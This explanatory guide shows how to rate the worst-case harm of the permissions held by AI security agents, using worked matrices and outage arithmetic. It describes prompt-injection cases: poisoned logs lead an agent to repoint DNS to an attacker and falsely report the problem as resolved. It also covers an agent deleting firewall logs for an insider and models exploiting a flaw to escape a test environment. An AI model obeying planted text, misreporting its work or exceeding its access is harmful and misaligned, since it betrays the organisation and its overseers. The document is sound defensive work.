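# Mapping Security-Tool Permissions to Their Worst-Case Harm

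## What is a permission-to-harm matrix, and why do security agents need one?

A permission-to-harm matrix is a table that an organisation draws up before it lets an AI agent operate its security tools. Each row lists one permission the agent could hold, the worst damage its misuse could do, and whether the organisation will grant it outright, grant it only if a person approves each use, or never grant it.

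Security agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The team spends much of its day investigating alerts. A tool flags unusual activity, an analyst gathers evidence from several other tools, and the activity often turns out to be harmless. A security agent is a language-model system that investigates these alerts and can call the security tools itself. Cloudflare (2026) describes a fairly cautious version in its Managed Defense service, where a group of specialised agents analyses alerts and passes recommendations to human analysts, while conventional code rather than the model collects the evidence.

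*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's research poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes other teams that go further, wiring agents into every stage of the work, from sorting alerts to responding without a person. At that last stage, an agent performs response actions, which are operations meant to contain an attack, such as cutting a computer off the network, disabling an account or deleting mail. There is a case for allowing this, since the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, expects that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". But each of these actions does damage when someone aims it at the wrong target.

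### The tools, and what a permission is

A SOC relies mainly on four kinds of tool. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and can isolate a machine from the network. The log platform, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects records from across the organisation in one searchable place and raises an alert when they match a detection rule. The identity platform holds user accounts and controls who can sign in to what, and defenders use it to disable accounts or force password changes. Playbook automation, or SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), runs prewritten sequences of steps across the other tools when an alert meets set conditions.

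These tools overlap and connect. As the Australian Signals Directorate's *What is SIEM?* explains, an organisation can link its SOAR platform to firewalls, endpoint security and vulnerability scanners, so access to the SOAR platform alone may extend to those systems too.

A permission, which many products call a scope, is a right to perform certain operations in a tool. It belongs to a credential, the key or token that a program presents when it calls the tool. The tool checks whether the credential carries the right, but it cannot check whether there is a good reason for the call. A token that can isolate an infected laptop can therefore also isolate the payroll server, unless someone has restricted it to certain machines. A permission can also allow more than the job requires. For example, a single "write" permission might cover both adding a note to an alert and permanently closing the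 alert.

Security practitioners sort damage into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the matrix has a column for each. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) takes its definitions of these terms from US federal law, which defines confidentiality as keeping access to information, and its disclosure, within authorised limits. An agent that can search every mailbox puts confidentiality at risk, because a search for a phishing message can also turn up the board's legal advice.

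Clayton State University's copy of *FIPS 199* defines a loss of integrity as "the unauthorized modification or destruction of information". In a SOC, this could mean that someone has quietly rewritten a detection rule to skip one attacker's server. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to information or a system. If an agent isolates the server that handles sign-ins, the whole staff may be unable to work, even though nobody has stolen or altered anything.

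### A matrix with three rows

The sample below is for an invented mid-sized company. Its harm columns describe worst-case harm, the most damage a permission allows if an attacker chooses every target and setting.

| Permission | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Serious: exposes whatever the logs hold, including staff activity, internal addresses and the odd password typed into the wrong box | None directly | Small: heavy searches slow the log platform | Grant, for the logs that investigations need |
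| Isolate a computer | None directly | Small: unsaved or half-finished work may be lost | Severe: cuts off servers that the whole company depends on | Grant with approval |
| Edit detection rules | None directly, though a later theft may go unseen | Severe: rules rewritten or switched off, so that an attack raises no alert | Moderate: a bad rule buries analysts in false alarms | Never grant |

Isolation has a severe row in the matrix because the same permission covers a receptionist's laptop and a database server. It has a reputation as a gentle response only because the machine stays intact and someone can reconnect it. By contrast, when someone misuses permission to edit detection rules, nothing breaks and no user complains that day. The harm comes later, when an attack goes undetected.

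"Small" and "severe" are rough ratings; a proper rating also weighs how many people or machines one misuse can affect and how fast someone can undo it. The decisions can also vary by company: one that has a second engineer review every rule change might reasonably let an agent propose edits.

### Why an agent is an unusual holder of permissions

Analysts and SOAR playbooks have held these same permissions for years, but agents need their own table because they choose actions differently. Engineers write a playbook's steps in advance. SecurityWeek, summarising US and Australian government guidance, describes playbooks as drawing on incident response and business continuity plans to determine automatic actions. An attacker may be able to trigger a playbook but cannot add a step to it. An analyst improvises, but can tell a line in a log from a manager's request. A security agent also improvises,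 but it works out its next step from text, much of it written by people outside the organisation, and it may mistake a line in that text for an instruction.

A SOC's agent has to read hostile text because that text is part of the evidence. Logs record what outsiders sent, and a phishing investigation starts with an email that a criminal wrote. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), practitioner Jeff Brown lists some of the places where outside text gets in: firewall logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts, support tickets, and vendor bulletins.

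Hostile text matters because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever a user types only as data. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so engineers can't separate the two in the same way. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever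 fully solve this problem.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. For example, an outsider has no right to disable an employee's account, but a security agent may. If the outsider can get the agent to read text they wrote, that text may be enough to make the agent disable the account.

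Researchers at the security start-up Tenet showed how an attacker can misuse an AI agent's permissions. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, an analyst asks an agent to review an event that the firewall has already blocked, and the record of that event contains the attacker's instructions. The agent then changes the organisation's DNS settings, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find its domain, so that the domain points to the attacker, and reports the issue as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, reports that Tenet told Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, whose platforms it used, about the attack in June and presented the work at DEF CON on 9 August.

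This evidence should be discounted somewhat because it comes from a demonstration rather than a real break-in, Claude Code is a general coding agent rather than a SOC product, and Tenet sells protection against rogue agents. Tenet's headline figure, that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, seems to rest on how many of them use the affected platforms. The number that have given one agent access to both the logs and the DNS settings is probably smaller. The mechanism still holds, though. The agent used only rights that somebody had given it, which is also why no alarm went off. Brown says "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line" when log reading is combined with control of live systems.

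An earlier case, in a product already on the market, had a milder outcome. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes an assistant that summarises logs for cloud customers. Text planted in a log could lead it to show the user a convincing phishing link, and Tenable warned that an attacker might also exploit the assistant's connections to other services. Google confirmed the finding and, by March 2025, had stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries. This limited what a misled model could show a user and did not depend on the model learning to spot planted instructions.

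The two cases share a weakness and differ mostly in what the software could do once misled. That difference still matters with better filtering, because some attacks get through and attackers who can write to a log can usually try again. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that layered defences cut successful attacks on three commercial models by about 90 per cent but left a residual vulnerability of 8.4 per cent.

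### The agent that deleted the firewall logs

The text that misleads an agent can also come from inside the organisation, as a direct request. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one invented scenario, an organisation sets up an agent to install software patches on company devices and gives it broad write access across the file system to do so. A malicious insider then asks the agent to apply the security patch on all endpoints and also to clean up the firewall logs.

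The agent does both, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The agencies explain that the agent deletes the logs "because its permissions allow this action".

The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows where an ordinary risk review would have gone wrong. A reviewer who started from the agent's purpose, installing patches, would worry about a faulty patch and could overlook the firewall logs. The reviewer would quickly notice the risk to those logs by starting from the agent's permission to change or delete any file on any device. Destroying the logs is a loss of integrity under the FIPS 199 definitions, and it would also hinder investigators, who would have needed them to work out what else the insider had done. The agencies' remedies include keeping agents in environments where they have no write access to logs.

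### Why the permission counts and the purpose does not

*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on guidance from the cloud provider AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training body, that rejects relying on a system prompt to keep an agent to its intended purpose. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that most agents receive from their developer. The patching agent's prompt could have included a line forbidding it to touch logs, but according to the guidance, prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". The guidance calls for setting the limit in the access system, where the model's interpretation of a sentence cannot change it. If a person cannot open a record through the normal application, an agent acting for that person should not be able to either.

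An agent's stated purpose can fail to limit what it does even when no attacker is involved. In its July 2026 statement, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a test in which OpenAI set several models a benchmark of hacking skill. To get the solution, the models went beyond their intended test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is a poor guide to everyday behaviour, but it does show that a clearly stated task doesn't limit the means a model uses to complete it. It also exposes a weakness in the matrix, because nobody had granted the models the access they gained, and a list of permissions limits harm only where the tools enforce it.

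The matrix applies a rule from a post by David C to each row. When a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of a prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The post also cites a stricter idea from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this would leave an agent with no privileges while it reads firewall logs, because their text can come from anonymous strangers on the internet. Few SOCs would find such an agent useful for response. The matrix is a compromise with this principle, and with each permission above zero the organisation accepts some risk in return for speed.

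A security agent will isolate the right laptop most of the time, so a team that plans only for the worst case may deny itself a useful tool while real attackers carry on. This objection is stronger against a matrix that only allows or forbids each permission than against one with a middle option. It is weaker still because the likelihood of harm is so hard to estimate. An attacker who finds wording that works on the agent will use it on purpose, and the agent's past good behaviour doesn't help predict that.

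Each row ends in one of three decisions. "Grant" means the agent may use the permission on its own, within any limits the row records. "Grant with approval" adds an approval gate, which means a named person must accept the action before it takes effect. "Never grant" means the agent's credential does not include the right. If the right to edit detection rules is never granted, a person can still edit them using a separate account. But if the agent reads a planted instruction to edit them and tries to, the log platform will reject the call.

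## How is the worst-case harm of one permission worked out?

The ratings in the three-row sample came from judgement, and two careful people could have filled in the cells differently. To make its ratings defensible, a team takes every permission through the same steps. It lists each operation the permission unlocks, assumes that an attacker picks the targets and settings, and writes down the worst result for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It then estimates the blast radius, or how many people, machines or records one misuse can affect, and how long the misuse would take to notice and to undo. From these it assigns an inherent rating, which is the severity before any safeguards, and then a residual rating, which is the severity after counting only the safeguards the agent cannot change.

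Parts of this procedure come from research on automated intrusion response systems, which detect an attack and choose a countermeasure without waiting for a person. Researchers have designed these systems since about 2000. Countermeasures such as blocking an address or stopping a service can also hurt the organisation, so the researchers needed a way to estimate the harm each one would do. Their models help with several steps of the procedure, although most are built on the assumption that whoever chooses the countermeasure is trying to protect the organisation.

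### Listing the operations

A permission's name is a poor guide to what it allows. In a hypothetical EDR product, a permission called "manage hosts" might let its holder isolate a computer, release it from isolation, remove it from the inventory and silence its alerts. A team that granted it so an agent could isolate laptops would have considered only one of the four operations, and perhaps not the most harmful one.

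Releasing a computer from isolation deserves its own line in the matrix. If the agent's permission to isolate computers also lets it release them, an attacker can try to talk the agent into reconnecting a compromised computer that analysts have isolated, and the theft of data can resume. In the sample matrix, isolation has no direct effect on confidentiality, which is right only where the product makes isolation and release separate permissions.

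Each operation also has settings. Isolation might be full or partial, last an hour or until someone lifts it, and apply to one computer or to a whole group in a single call. The list should record the most damaging value of each setting, along with every target the credential can reach. If an operation can start a playbook, the list should also include everything the playbook does. Trying the credential in a test environment also helps, because the documentation may be out of date.

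### Letting an attacker choose

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, formally define when an agent exceeds its task. They describe a tool call by the agent making it, the tool, and the arguments, which are the details passed to the tool. They assume that each request has a smallest set of calls that would do what the user wants, and they define any call outside that set as privilege escalation. Because the arguments are part of the call, an agent asked to isolate laptop 14 escalates its privileges if it isolates laptop 15, even though it uses the right tool and a permission it holds.

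This account assumes the attacker knows how the system works and which tools it has. They can plant text in what those tools return, but cannot alter the model or make the agent's calls directly. A worst-case rating nevertheless follows David C's rule and treats the attacker as if they could use the tools directly, because although planted text will often fail, nobody can list in advance the calls it will produce.

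Defenders met a simpler form of this problem long before language models. counter.spy (2002), a self-described newbie on the mailing list for the intrusion detection program Snort, had tested a product that blocked an attacking address for half an hour. counter.spy found that an outsider could stop administrators from connecting to their own machines by sending fake attacks with forged source addresses. This is one pseudonymous account of one product, but the logic is easy to follow. The outsider had no right to block anyone, but the product would block the address the outsider supplied.

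An attacker can also choose the order in which computers are isolated. To prolong an outage, they would isolate the security team's workstations first, then its chat server, and then everyone else's computers. A team that assumes an agent would isolate computers at random will therefore underestimate the damage and the time it takes to notice and repair it.

It can be hard to decide where a "worst result" stops. Isolating a hospital computer could delay a test result, and the delay could contribute to a death. One workable rule is to follow every consequence the team can identify from the organisation's records or staff, and to stop where the harm would need a second, unrelated failure. This rule leaves room for disagreement, so the team should record in the row where it stopped. Harm that requires two permissions together needs a separate check, because neither permission's row would show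 it.

### Rating the three kinds of loss

FIPS 199, the US standard that supplied the definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability, also defines three levels of impact. NIST wrote them for federal information and information systems, so applying them to an agent's permissions is an adaptation. They suit this use because they describe the effect on the organisation, and a manager outside the security team can dispute the level given to a permission.

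| Level | Effect under FIPS 199 | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited: the organisation still performs its main functions, but noticeably less well | One employee's laptop is offline for half an hour |
| Moderate | Serious: it still performs its main functions, but significantly less well | The sales department loses its computers for a day |
| High | Severe or catastrophic: it cannot perform one or more of its main functions | Nobody can sign in |

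The standard also considers damage to assets, financial loss and harm to people, and it rates any effect that involves loss of life as High. In the earlier sample, "small" corresponds to Low, "serious" to Moderate and "severe" to High.

Next the team needs a way to combine several ratings into one. FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant control system that holds sensor readings and routine administrative information. Losing the integrity or availability of the readings would have a High impact, while losing their confidentiality would have none. For the administrative information, the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability is Low. The system gets the higher of the two ratings for each kind of loss, which makes it Low for confidentiality and High for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to Moderate, because an intruder could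 also learn how the system itself works.

NIST's companion standard, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006), reduces those three values to the highest one, which is called the high-water mark rule. A system with at least one High is therefore a high-impact system. Under the same rule, a permission with no effect on confidentiality, a Low effect on integrity and a High effect on availability has an inherent rating of High.

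Averaging the three values would let harmlessness in one respect offset disaster in another. A company that cannot trade because its servers are offline is no better off because nobody read its files. However, the rule loses detail. Host isolation and editing detection rules are both rated High, but a limit on how many computers an agent can isolate does not protect a detection rule. The row should therefore keep all three values beside the overall rating.

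### Estimating how far the damage spreads

The simplest measure of blast radius is a count of the computers, accounts or messages that one misuse can affect. Counting works badly when some targets matter much more than others. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) therefore gives each target points for criticality, meaning its importance to the organisation. Firewalls, routers and DNS servers (which translate internet names into addresses) get five points, mail and web servers four, Unix workstations two, and Windows workstations one.

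They multiply the points by a base figure for the type of attack:

damage cost = criticality × base damage

An attack that makes its target unavailable has a base damage of 30, so its damage is 150 against a firewall and 60 against a Unix workstation. The points reflect networks of the time, and a company today would probably put its identity platform at the top. The figures have no unit and show only which losses the researchers judged to be worse than others.

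Criticality points are assigned to each machine separately, so they don't account for the other machines that depend on it. *Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (Toth and Kruegel, 2002) includes these dependencies by modelling the services on a network, their users, and what each service and user needs in order to work. Before applying a countermeasure, the system tests it on the model, calculates how much of its normal capability each service and user would keep, and assigns a penalty in proportion to the loss.

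In an invented example, a DNS server has a penalty of 5 if it stops. Mail, payroll and the web shop, which cannot work without it, have penalties of 10, 20 and 50. A count of isolated computers would be one, but the penalties for losing the server total 85. If a backup server keeps the three services running at half their normal capability, the total falls to 45, which is 5 for the server plus half of the services' combined 80.

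Toth and Kruegel use their model to find the countermeasure with the smallest penalty. Someone rating a permission can use the same model to find the target with the largest penalty. The answer will be only as accurate as the map of dependencies, and few organisations have a complete one. A useful substitute is to ask the people who run each main service which five machines they would least like to lose.

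### Estimating how long the damage lasts

Reversibility covers whether someone can undo an action and how fast. It should be assessed together with how long people take to notice the damage, since they can't start repairing it until they know about it. Calls to the help desk reveal a mass isolation within minutes, whereas a rewritten detection rule might go unnoticed for months.

The time to undo an action includes working out what to reverse, so it is longer than the reversal itself. One click may reconnect a computer, but if the agent isolated several computers for good reasons that same morning, someone has to work out which ones are safe to release. Some consequences also remain after the action is undone. Reconnecting a shop's till does not bring back the customers who left, and an outsider who read a document the agent disclosed still knows what it said.

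Safeguards can shorten the time to undo, but they belong in the residual rating. If deleted mail can be recovered for 30 days, the inherent rating for the permission to delete mail still assumes the mail is gone for good, and only the residual rating takes recovery into account. If the team merged the two ratings and someone later cut the recovery period to one day, nothing in the row would show that the rating had depended on 30 days.

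### What the response-cost models add

Lee and colleagues use damage cost to decide whether a detected attack deserves a response at all. They give each response a cost of its own, built in the same way:

response cost = criticality × base response cost

The system responds only if the damage cost is at least as large as the response cost, and otherwise just records the attack. When an outsider gains full control of a machine, the base damage cost is 100 and the base response cost is 60, so the system responds. For a simple scan for weaknesses, the figures are 2 and 5, so it only records the scan. An attack may be only partly complete when the system detects it, so the researchers also include a measure of its progress. For this decision they set progress to 100 per cent, because the system should compare the response cost with the most damage the attack could do.

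Both formulas multiply cost by criticality, so criticality cancels out when the two costs are compared. The system therefore reaches the same decision about a firewall as about a receptionist's computer, although interrupting the firewall could stop the whole company. A permission matrix needs a separate estimate of the response cost for each important target.

Their treatment of false alarms is more useful here, because an attacker who controls a security agent is producing false alarms on purpose and choosing their targets. When the system responds to something harmless, the organisation bears the cost of the response plus a penalty for disturbing legitimate work. The researchers suggest that, if the system cuts off a legitimate connection, the penalty can equal the damage from an attack that makes the same target unavailable. On a DNS server, that is 30 × 5, or 150.

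Lee and colleagues tested their approach on seven weeks of traffic from a simulated military network, with attacks inserted by the dataset's creators. Models that responded to every attack they detected had costs about 10 per cent higher than models that ignored attacks costing less than the response. All the models were wrong on fewer than 0.2 per cent of events, and accuracy was not closely related to cost. The 10 per cent difference depends on the researchers' own cost figures and their assumption that the right response prevents all the damage. Still, the comparison shows that better detection alone doesn't determine whether a response is worthwhile.

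Strasburg, Stakhanova and colleagues (2009) judge a response by the damage the intrusion threatens, how effective the response would be, and what the response costs the system. Stakhanova, Strasburg and colleagues (2012) say that measuring such costs consistently is one of the main difficulties in the field. They built their method into an add-on for Snort and ran it on the same family of military test data and on real network traffic.

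Only the last of Strasburg and colleagues' three factors applies to worst-case harm. In ordinary use, isolating a laptop may stop it from spreading ransomware, and the prevented damage offsets the lost work. When an attacker chooses which laptop to isolate, there is no prevented damage to subtract. The benefits of a permission matter when the organisation decides whether to grant it, but they should not lower the estimate of the harm its misuse could do.

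Mixing benefit and harm in one figure can also hide the harm. The return on response investment, a formula that *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* (2014) examines, is:

RORI = [(ICb − RC) − OC] ÷ (CD + OC) × 100

ICb is the impact of the intrusion if nobody responds, and RC is the combined impact of the intrusion and the response. OC is the cost of setting up and running the response, and CD is collateral damage, meaning new costs that the response adds.

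Suppose an intrusion would cost 100, a response reduces that to 20, the response costs 10 to run, and it causes 1,000 in collateral damage. The formula gives 70 ÷ 1,010 × 100, or about 7. The result is positive even though the response does far more harm than the intrusion, because collateral damage appears only in the denominator, where it can lower the score but not make it negative. A user could avoid this by also including collateral damage in RC, but the formula would then count it twice.

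*Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* lists other faults in the formula. It is undefined when the organisation does nothing, which is often an option worth comparing, and it doesn't account for the size of the infrastructure. The absolute impacts are also hard to estimate, and people find it easier to judge the ratio of one to another.

### Host isolation, with numbers

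The worked row below uses invented figures. A company gives its security agent permission to isolate any of 6,000 computers, or hosts. The EDR product accepts 60 isolations a minute. Releasing a host requires a separate permission, which the agent does not have. An attacker plants text that makes the agent isolate hosts as fast as it can, and the security team notices and stops it after 20 minutes.

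By then 1,200 hosts are offline. The team can release 120 an hour, because someone checks each host for a real infection before reconnecting it. The last host comes back ten hours later.

Host-hours measure an outage by multiplying the number of hosts by the hours each one is offline. In the first 20 minutes, the number of isolated hosts climbs steadily from zero to 1,200. The average is 600, so this period adds 600 × 1/3, or 200 host-hours. Over the next ten hours, the number falls steadily back to zero, which adds 600 × 10, or 6,000, for a total of 6,200 host-hours.

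For n hosts isolated at a steady pace over t hours, and a release rate of u hosts an hour, the same sum is:

host-hours = (n × t ÷ 2) + (n² ÷ 2u)

Most of the harm comes from the second part, the queue for release. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Case | Hosts isolated | Time to release them all | Host-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1,200 | 10 hours | 6,200 |
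| Team notices after 10 minutes | 600 | 5 hours | 1,550 |
| Team notices after 100 minutes | 6,000 | 50 hours | 155,000 |
| A script releases 3,600 hosts an hour, unchecked | 1,200 | 20 minutes | 400 |
| Tool allows five isolations an hour | 5 | Under 3 minutes | Under 2 |

Halving the time to notice cuts the total by three quarters, because fewer hosts go offline and each waits in a shorter queue. Doubling the release rate would only roughly halve the total. The unchecked script is attractive but risky, because an attacker could start a mass isolation to get a hurried team to reconnect one host that should have stayed offline.

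The calculation also slightly underestimates the harm, because it assumes that work on releasing hosts begins as soon as someone notices the problem. With 1,200 hosts offline, each hour of delay adds 1,200 host-hours. An hour's delay is quite likely if the attacker has isolated the computers that analysts use to release hosts.

The inherent rating for availability is High. The attacker chooses which hosts go first, so the 1,200 would include the servers that handle sign-ins and payments, and the company could not perform some of its main functions. Integrity is Low because people would lose work when their connections drop, and confidentiality is unaffected. The high-water mark makes the whole row High.

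A cap of five isolations an hour, set in the tool so that the agent cannot raise it, reduces the worst-case harm by more than 99.9 per cent. The worst an attacker can do is use all five at once. Isolating five hosts for 20 minutes loses about 1.7 host-hours, and releasing them adds about 0.1.

That figure alone does not justify lowering the residual rating, because host-hours count a sign-in server and a spare laptop equally. If the company has five sign-in servers, an attacker who can isolate five machines will choose those. If 5,000 employees then cannot work for 20 minutes, the company loses almost 1,700 hours of working time. It loses more if administrators also need those servers to sign in and release them from isolation.

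The residual rating can fall to Low if the tool also blocks the isolation of listed critical servers. The worst case is then that an attacker takes five ordinary computers offline for about 20 minutes, assuming someone notices. If nobody notices for 12 hours overnight, the agent could isolate 60 hosts in batches of five and cause about 400 host-hours of disruption, so the row should record who watches for repeated isolations at night.

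An instruction in the agent's system prompt to isolate no more than five hosts does not count towards the residual rating, because planted text might override it. Neither does a cap that the agent can edit through another of its permissions. Such measures may well prevent accidents, but they cannot be relied on to limit the worst an attacker could do.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks on a grid, with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a colour in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. A grid can also give very different risks the same rating, or rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

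The last of these faults is easy to reproduce with an invented grid. The grid counts a likelihood of 10 per cent a year or more as "high", and also a loss of more than £1 million. A risk that is high on both counts is red, and one that is high on only one is amber. Suppose one risk has a 9 per cent chance a year of causing a £10 million loss, so its expected loss is £900,000 a year. A second has an 11 per cent chance a year of causing a £1.1 million loss, so its expected loss is £121,000 a year. The grid colours the first amber and the second red, although the first has more than seven times the expected loss.

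Cox found that grids do worst when rare events tend to be severe and common ones mild, as is the case for many real hazards. The grids can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice. He also argued that people cannot objectively assign an uncertain consequence to a severity band, and that the bands are no basis for dividing a budget between safeguards.

A related problem is doing arithmetic on ordinal scores, which show only order. First and second place in a race, for example, don't show how far apart the runners finished. *REACT* (2024), which describes an automated response system for vehicles, scores a response's effects on availability and on performance as 0, 1, 10 or 100. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get the cost of the response.

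Suppose the two weights are equal. A response with the worst possible effect on availability and none on performance scores 100 in total, while one with the second-worst effect on both scores 20. If the same four levels are relabelled 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first response scores 3 and the second scores 4, so the second now ranks as more harmful even though neither response has changed. The wide spacing in *REACT* reflects a judgement that one severe effect outweighs several lesser ones. That judgement may be sound, but it needs to be justified because the ranking depends on the spacing.

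Measuring harm in money would avoid the problem if anyone had reliable figures. *Survivor* (2019), which presents a system for keeping computers running during an intrusion, uses words such as "low" and "high" because monetary estimates need accurate asset values and records of past intrusions, and its designers assume that neither exists. They accept that the words are open to bias and inaccuracy. Lee and colleagues similarly cite the risk-analysis literature, which finds that attempts to quantify every factor usually produce misleading results. They recommend judging relative size instead, although they still multiply and add their own relative scores.

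### What survives the criticism

The reversal in the £10 million example does not affect the inherent rating, because that rating has no likelihood axis. The high-water mark, which takes the highest of several levels, also passes the relabelling test because it depends only on their order. The result is the same whether the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100. However, High must mean about the same thing in each column, so all three columns should use the FIPS 199 descriptions of the effect on the organisation.

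Cox's criticism doesn't apply to host-hours either, because they have a real unit, and 6,200 host-hours are four times as many as 1,550. The inputs may be wrong, but anyone can replace them and repeat the calculation. The criticism does apply to the coarseness of the levels, but the host-hour figures make up for it. The table's cases with 1,200 and 6,000 isolated hosts would both be High, and a team deciding whether to pay for faster detection needs to see the difference between them.

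Cox's point about uncertain consequences applies only partly here, because everyone rates the worst of the possible outcomes, which removes one source of disagreement. People can still disagree about how far to follow the consequences and whether a day without email stops a main function. Having two people rate each row separately and then discuss the rows where they differ would at least reveal those disagreements.

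### Why likelihood is left out

The harm rating leaves out the likelihood of misuse, so a reassuring guess about attackers cannot lower it from High to Moderate. An engineer can estimate how often a disk will fail, but an agent's clean record gives no such estimate of misuse, because attackers deliberately try to cause it. The likelihood of misuse also changes whenever the company replaces the model, connects a new source of text or attracts a new attacker. What the isolation permission allows stays the same until somebody changes the tool or its reach.

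The inherent rating doesn't reflect how easily a permission can be exploited. A permission that only a malicious employee could exploit gets the same rating as one that any stranger could reach by sending an email, though a company with limited staff should deal with the second one first. The row can describe that exposure in words, such as "reads mail from outside", so that it can influence the decision without changing the severity. A company that eventually has good records of how often attacks on its agents succeed could use a frequency instead, and multiply it by host-hours rather than by a score from one to three.

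## How large an outage can response permissions cause?

Defensive actions have caused real outages far larger than the one in the isolation example, which used invented figures. An outage is self-inflicted when an organisation's own defensive action causes it. The largest self-inflicted outages began with a mistake by a person or a conventional program, not an AI agent. They still help a team rate an agent's permissions, because a tool carries out a command the same way whoever sends it.

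A SOC's response actions mostly fall into six kinds, and each interrupts something different.

| Action | What stops working | Who can undo it | What slows the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate computers | Each computer's network use, and any service it runs for others | Anyone with the release permission | Checking each computer for a real infection |
| Disable accounts or revoke sessions | Email, files and every application behind the sign-in | Identity administrators | Telling false alarms from stolen passwords |
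| Block addresses or domains | Everything that shares the address or needs the domain | Firewall or DNS administrators | Finding the block, which looks like a fault at the other end |
| Quarantine files | Every program that needs the file | The security tool's administrators or its maker | Ruling out a real infection |
| Wipe devices | The device, plus any data with no other copy | Nobody; support staff must set it up again | Rebuilding devices one by one |
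| Push a policy or update | Possibly every managed computer at once | Whoever published it, if the computers can still receive a correction | Visiting the computers that cannot |

How long an outage lasts depends heavily on whether a correction can still reach the affected machines. An operator can use a console to release an isolated computer remotely, but someone may have to fix a computer in person if it crashes each time it starts.

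### Isolating computers

Isolation is one of the easier actions to undo because the computer stays connected to the security service. According to Microsoft, when its Defender security suite isolates a computer, it blocks all network traffic except what the service needs. An operator can then release the computer remotely.

In 2026 Microsoft added a feature that isolates computers without waiting for a person, using what it calls AI-driven correlation of alerts. At QNET, a direct-selling company, the feature isolated an infected computer 128 seconds after the first alert. Analysis took most of that time, and the isolation took 12 seconds. These figures come from Microsoft's success story about its own product, but they show how quickly the command takes effect.

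The automatic feature is also limited to workstations, and it ends isolation after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. An agent that calls a product's ordinary isolation command may have neither limit. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, warns that autonomous response can isolate a production server by mistake. In *Prevent Mass Isolation While Allowing Single Endpoint Isolation*, Elsherif asks the security company Huntress for a way to stop anything from isolating all 700 of an organisation's endpoints at once. The concern is reasonable, but the request doesn't describe an actual incident.

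The permission to isolate devices may also affect devices outside the list of managed computers. My TechDecisions describes a Defender action called "contain", for devices that don't run the security software. Defender cannot isolate such a device, so it makes the managed computers around the device block its traffic. Any administrator who could isolate a device could also contain one. A team that counted only its managed computers would miss devices such as an old server that runs the warehouse.

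### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

A user whose sessions are revoked usually just has to sign in again, while a user whose account is disabled is locked out until someone restores it. In April 2025, Microsoft set out to revoke sessions, but for some customers the effect was close to having accounts disabled.

Microsoft Entra ID is a cloud identity platform that checks sign-ins for Microsoft 365 and many other applications. After a person signs in, their application holds a refresh token, which lets it renew access without asking for the password again. Microsoft normally logs only metadata about these tokens. According to a company statement reproduced in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), Microsoft found on Friday 18 April that it had been logging some of the tokens themselves for a small percentage of users. A stolen token can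 let a thief into an account, but Microsoft had no indication that anyone had misused the logged tokens.

Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens. Each affected user should only have had to sign in one extra time. But the procedure also set off false alerts about possibly leaked credentials in Entra ID Protection, the part of the platform that estimates whether someone has compromised an account. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes one administrator who saw the affected users' risk go "from zero to high" with no other sign of trouble.

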